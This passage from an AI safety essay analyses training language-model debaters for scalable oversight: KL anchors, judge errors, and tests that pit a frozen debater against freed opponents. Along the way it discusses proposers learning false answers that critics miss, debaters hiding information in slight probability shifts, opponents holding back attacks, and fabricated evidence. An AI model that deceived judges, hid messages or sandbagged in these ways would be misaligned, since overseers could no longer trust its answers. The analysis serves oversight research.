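Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model in prover-estimator debate, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger models judged the final subclaims. The proposer had a KL penalty towards its starting model. The estimator, which apparently had no KL penalty, learned to match its probabilities to the judges' verdicts. It received five updates for each proposer update, in line with the theoretical recommendation to update the estimator more often.

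Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors varied widely from one update to the next. The proposer's average reward remained mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model hardly changed. Many subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Versions with three and eight billion parameters had similar problems.

The main cause was probably the proposer's reward rather than its penalty, even though the proposer was the more constrained player. Either a tight penalty or a reward that gave the proposer nothing to learn from would keep the KL divergence flat, but the incoherent subclaims and noisy verdicts suggest that the reward was responsible.

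Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and gradient-based training, and argue that it isn't merely a matter of scale. Their evidence for this is limited because the debates were shallow and the largest model took four days to complete 120 iterations. Kenton and colleagues achieved stable debate training with a much more capable model and a simpler protocol. Still, the experiments show that suitable incentives don't guarantee that models will learn to follow them.

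For future attempts at joint training, Guan and Hou suggest slower updates for the proposer and stricter KL penalties. Stricter penalties might stabilize training, but they could also keep the proposer further from the near-best policy that the theorem requires.

### True answers rejected and false answers accepted

When the guarantee fails, the judge's error depends on which role the honest debater plays. The judge rejects a true answer if an anchored honest proposer loses to a free critic, and accepts a false answer if an anchored honest critic loses to a free proposer.

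Irving and colleagues originally proposed using debate only in training, after which developers would use the model's answer without running the debate. Both kinds of judge error would then matter only through their effect on the rewards. If the judge rejects a share t of true answers and accepts a share f of false ones, the difference in win rate between true and false answers is 1 − t − f, so an extra percentage point of either error reduces it equally.

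But training tends to reduce one error and increase the other. The proposer learns to give true answers that survive criticism, which lowers t, and false answers that the judge accepts, which raises f.

Suppose the proposer is initially correct 80% of the time, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over 100 types. Correct answers win 70% of debates. The critic overlooks one type of wrong answer, which wins 95% of debates, while each of the other 99 types wins 5%. The judge therefore initially accepts 6% of wrong answers. The next table shows the results of training the proposer while these win rates stay fixed.

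| Proposer's penalty weight | Share of answers that are of the overlooked type |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 3% |
| 0.05 | 27% |
| 0.02 | 99.8% |

Acceptances of false answers therefore matter more in training, even when they start out rare. Rejections of true answers contribute to the problem, because the type of false answer that the critic overlooks would have no advantage if true answers always won. An anchor on the proposer limits the damage, but an anchor on the critic may be why it overlooks this type of answer.

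When debate is also used after deployment, both errors cause direct harm. In doubly-efficient debate, developers trust the proposer's output unless the critic objects. Suppose 1% of answers are false, and the critic objects to 90% of the false answers and 20% of the true ones. Then only one objection in 23 is justified. People would waste a lot of time on false alarms and might start to ignore the critic.

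False acceptances are still the more dangerous error when the stakes are high, because people may act on the false answers. Irving and colleagues similarly consider honest ignorance fine but warn that successful lies could be disastrous.

Buhl and colleagues propose an especially cautious check, in which developers use a research paper only if it passes every one of several debates. If each debate wrongly rejects 10% of sound papers, ten independent debates reject 65% of them. If each debate catches 30% of flawed papers, only 3% get through all ten. Repeating the debate helps against chance errors, but an anchored critic that almost never raises a certain kind of flaw will miss it in all ten.

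A developer mainly worried about false acceptances should therefore be more cautious about anchoring the critic than about anchoring the proposer. Leaving the critic unanchored is also risky, because the proposer learns almost nothing from a critic that beats nearly everything.

### Testing an honest debater against freed opponents

The win rate in training is not evidence of either kind of guarantee, because it averages only over the arguments B used while penalized, and a guarantee must also cover the arguments B avoided. This is why A's win rate collapsed in the worked game with plain replies, rebuttals and tricks once B was free of the penalty.

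*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that developers can tell whether training has succeeded from A's average payoff, because a frequently dishonest A can't match an honest one's payoff. This check works only if B's replies are close to the best available. Against an anchored B, a dishonest A may get a high enough payoff to pass it.

As a more informative check, Buhl and colleagues propose holding the proposer fixed and training the critic further to find out whether the proposer has been deliberately avoiding good strategies. Running this check with several penalty weights could also test the anchor's effect. No published experiment appears to have done this with language-model debaters.

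The developer would first freeze A and collect questions with known answers. When A is the proposer, it should defend correct answers, and when A is the critic, its opponents should defend wrong ones. Otherwise A might lose just because it was on the wrong side. The developer would then train new opponents at smaller and smaller values of β, ending at zero. The opponents should start from several references, including honest, neutral and misleading ones. Continuing each run from the previous opponent would make difficult attacks easier to learn, and a few fresh runs might find other attacks.

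The results should include A's lowest win rate, the share of true answers the judge rejected, and the share of false answers the judge accepted, because a single average could hide a serious weakness in one role.

Suppose A in the worked game is trained with α = 0.1 against a B with an honest reference and β = 1, and is then frozen. The table shows how often A wins against each new opponent.

| New opponent's β | Reference uses the trick 1% of the time | 30% | 60% |
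|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.788 | 0.539 | 0.364 |
| 0.3 | 0.758 | 0.349 | 0.254 |
| 0.1 | 0.326 | 0.208 | 0.205 |
| 0.03 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.204 |

A test that used only the honest reference and stopped at β = 0.3 would miss almost all of the weakness. A misleading reference reveals much of it at β = 1. At β = 0.03, all the opponents use the trick nearly every time, so the choice of reference no longer matters. If the columns of a real test still differed at the smallest weight, some opponents would probably have missed an attack that others found.

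The lowest of several measured win rates tends to fall below the true rate by chance. Suppose A's true win rate is 50% against each of 18 opponents, and the developer measures each with 400 debates. The lowest measured win rate will be about 4.5 percentage points too low on average. To avoid this, the developer can use one set of questions to find the strongest opponent and another to measure A's win rate against it.

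Two further runs would help explain a low win rate. Attacking A's reference in the same way would show whether training had made A easier or harder to beat. The other run would train a copy of A with a smaller α against the successful attack. If the copy found an honest answer to the attack, the anchor was the cause; if it didn't, the cause is more likely the judge or the model's ability.

Even a good result wouldn't prove A is safe. As with the Go programs, an attack nobody has found yet might still beat it. A capable opponent might also hold back its best attacks. Debate is also meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, and the judge may make different mistakes on those.

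The test also doesn't show how A wins. A could support a true answer with fabricated evidence, so someone would have to check its arguments as well as the verdicts.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can use its arguments to convey information unrelated to the question without losing the debate. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge tolerates small errors in the proposer's stated probabilities. The proposer can therefore signal by shifting them slightly up or down, conveying more information over many rounds. The paper suggests looking for errors that persist across several rounds, which would limit this particular method.

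An anchor on A helps with this problem. If the reference reveals nothing about the hidden information, A's arguments can reveal no more than A's average KL divergence from the reference. An A that stays within 0.1 nats of the reference over a whole debate can reveal at most about 0.14 bits. Loosening α to improve A's win rate would weaken this protection, and a test that measured only win rates wouldn't detect the change.

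### Separate weights in a shared model

When one model plays both roles, developers can still use two penalty weights. Each training text belongs to one role, so the training program can apply α to the proposer's texts and β to the critic's. But training in either role updates the same network, so behavior learned in one role can spread to the other.

If the network can use the prompts to keep the roles completely separate, each role follows its own best-response formula. Now take the opposite extreme, where a habit must be equally common in both roles. If the roles share a reference and carry equal weight in training, the best shared policy multiplies the habit's odds by

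exp( (change in A's win rate + change in B's win rate) / (α + β) )

where each change is the effect of the habit on the win rate of the role that uses it.

Suppose fabricating evidence lowers the proposer's win rate by 0.1 and raises the critic's by 0.3, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01. A separate proposer's odds of fabricating would fall to about 0.37 of their original value. If the two roles fully share the habit, the odds rise by a factor of 6.2 in both, even though fabrication makes the proposer lose more often. Raising α to 1 would cut this factor to 1.2, but the stronger anchor on the proposer would restrain the critic equally.

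Real networks probably fall between these extremes. Developers can measure the spillover by training only the critic's role for a while and checking how far the proposer's answers move. They should also report the KL divergence of each role separately, since an average of one nat could mean one nat in each role, or almost zero in one role and nearly two in the other.

Sharing a network also complicates the theory, because a best response is the best one debater can do while the other's policy stays fixed, and in a shared network changing one policy may change both. For the same reason, the test with freed opponents needs a separate frozen copy of A.

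Guan and Hou trained a separate copy of the same starting model for each role. This prevents spillover, but it takes more memory and allows the debaters' abilities to diverge. A compromise that needs less memory would be to freeze one base model and give each role its own small set of trainable weights. The debaters would still share most of their knowledge, and each penalty would affect only the role it was meant for.
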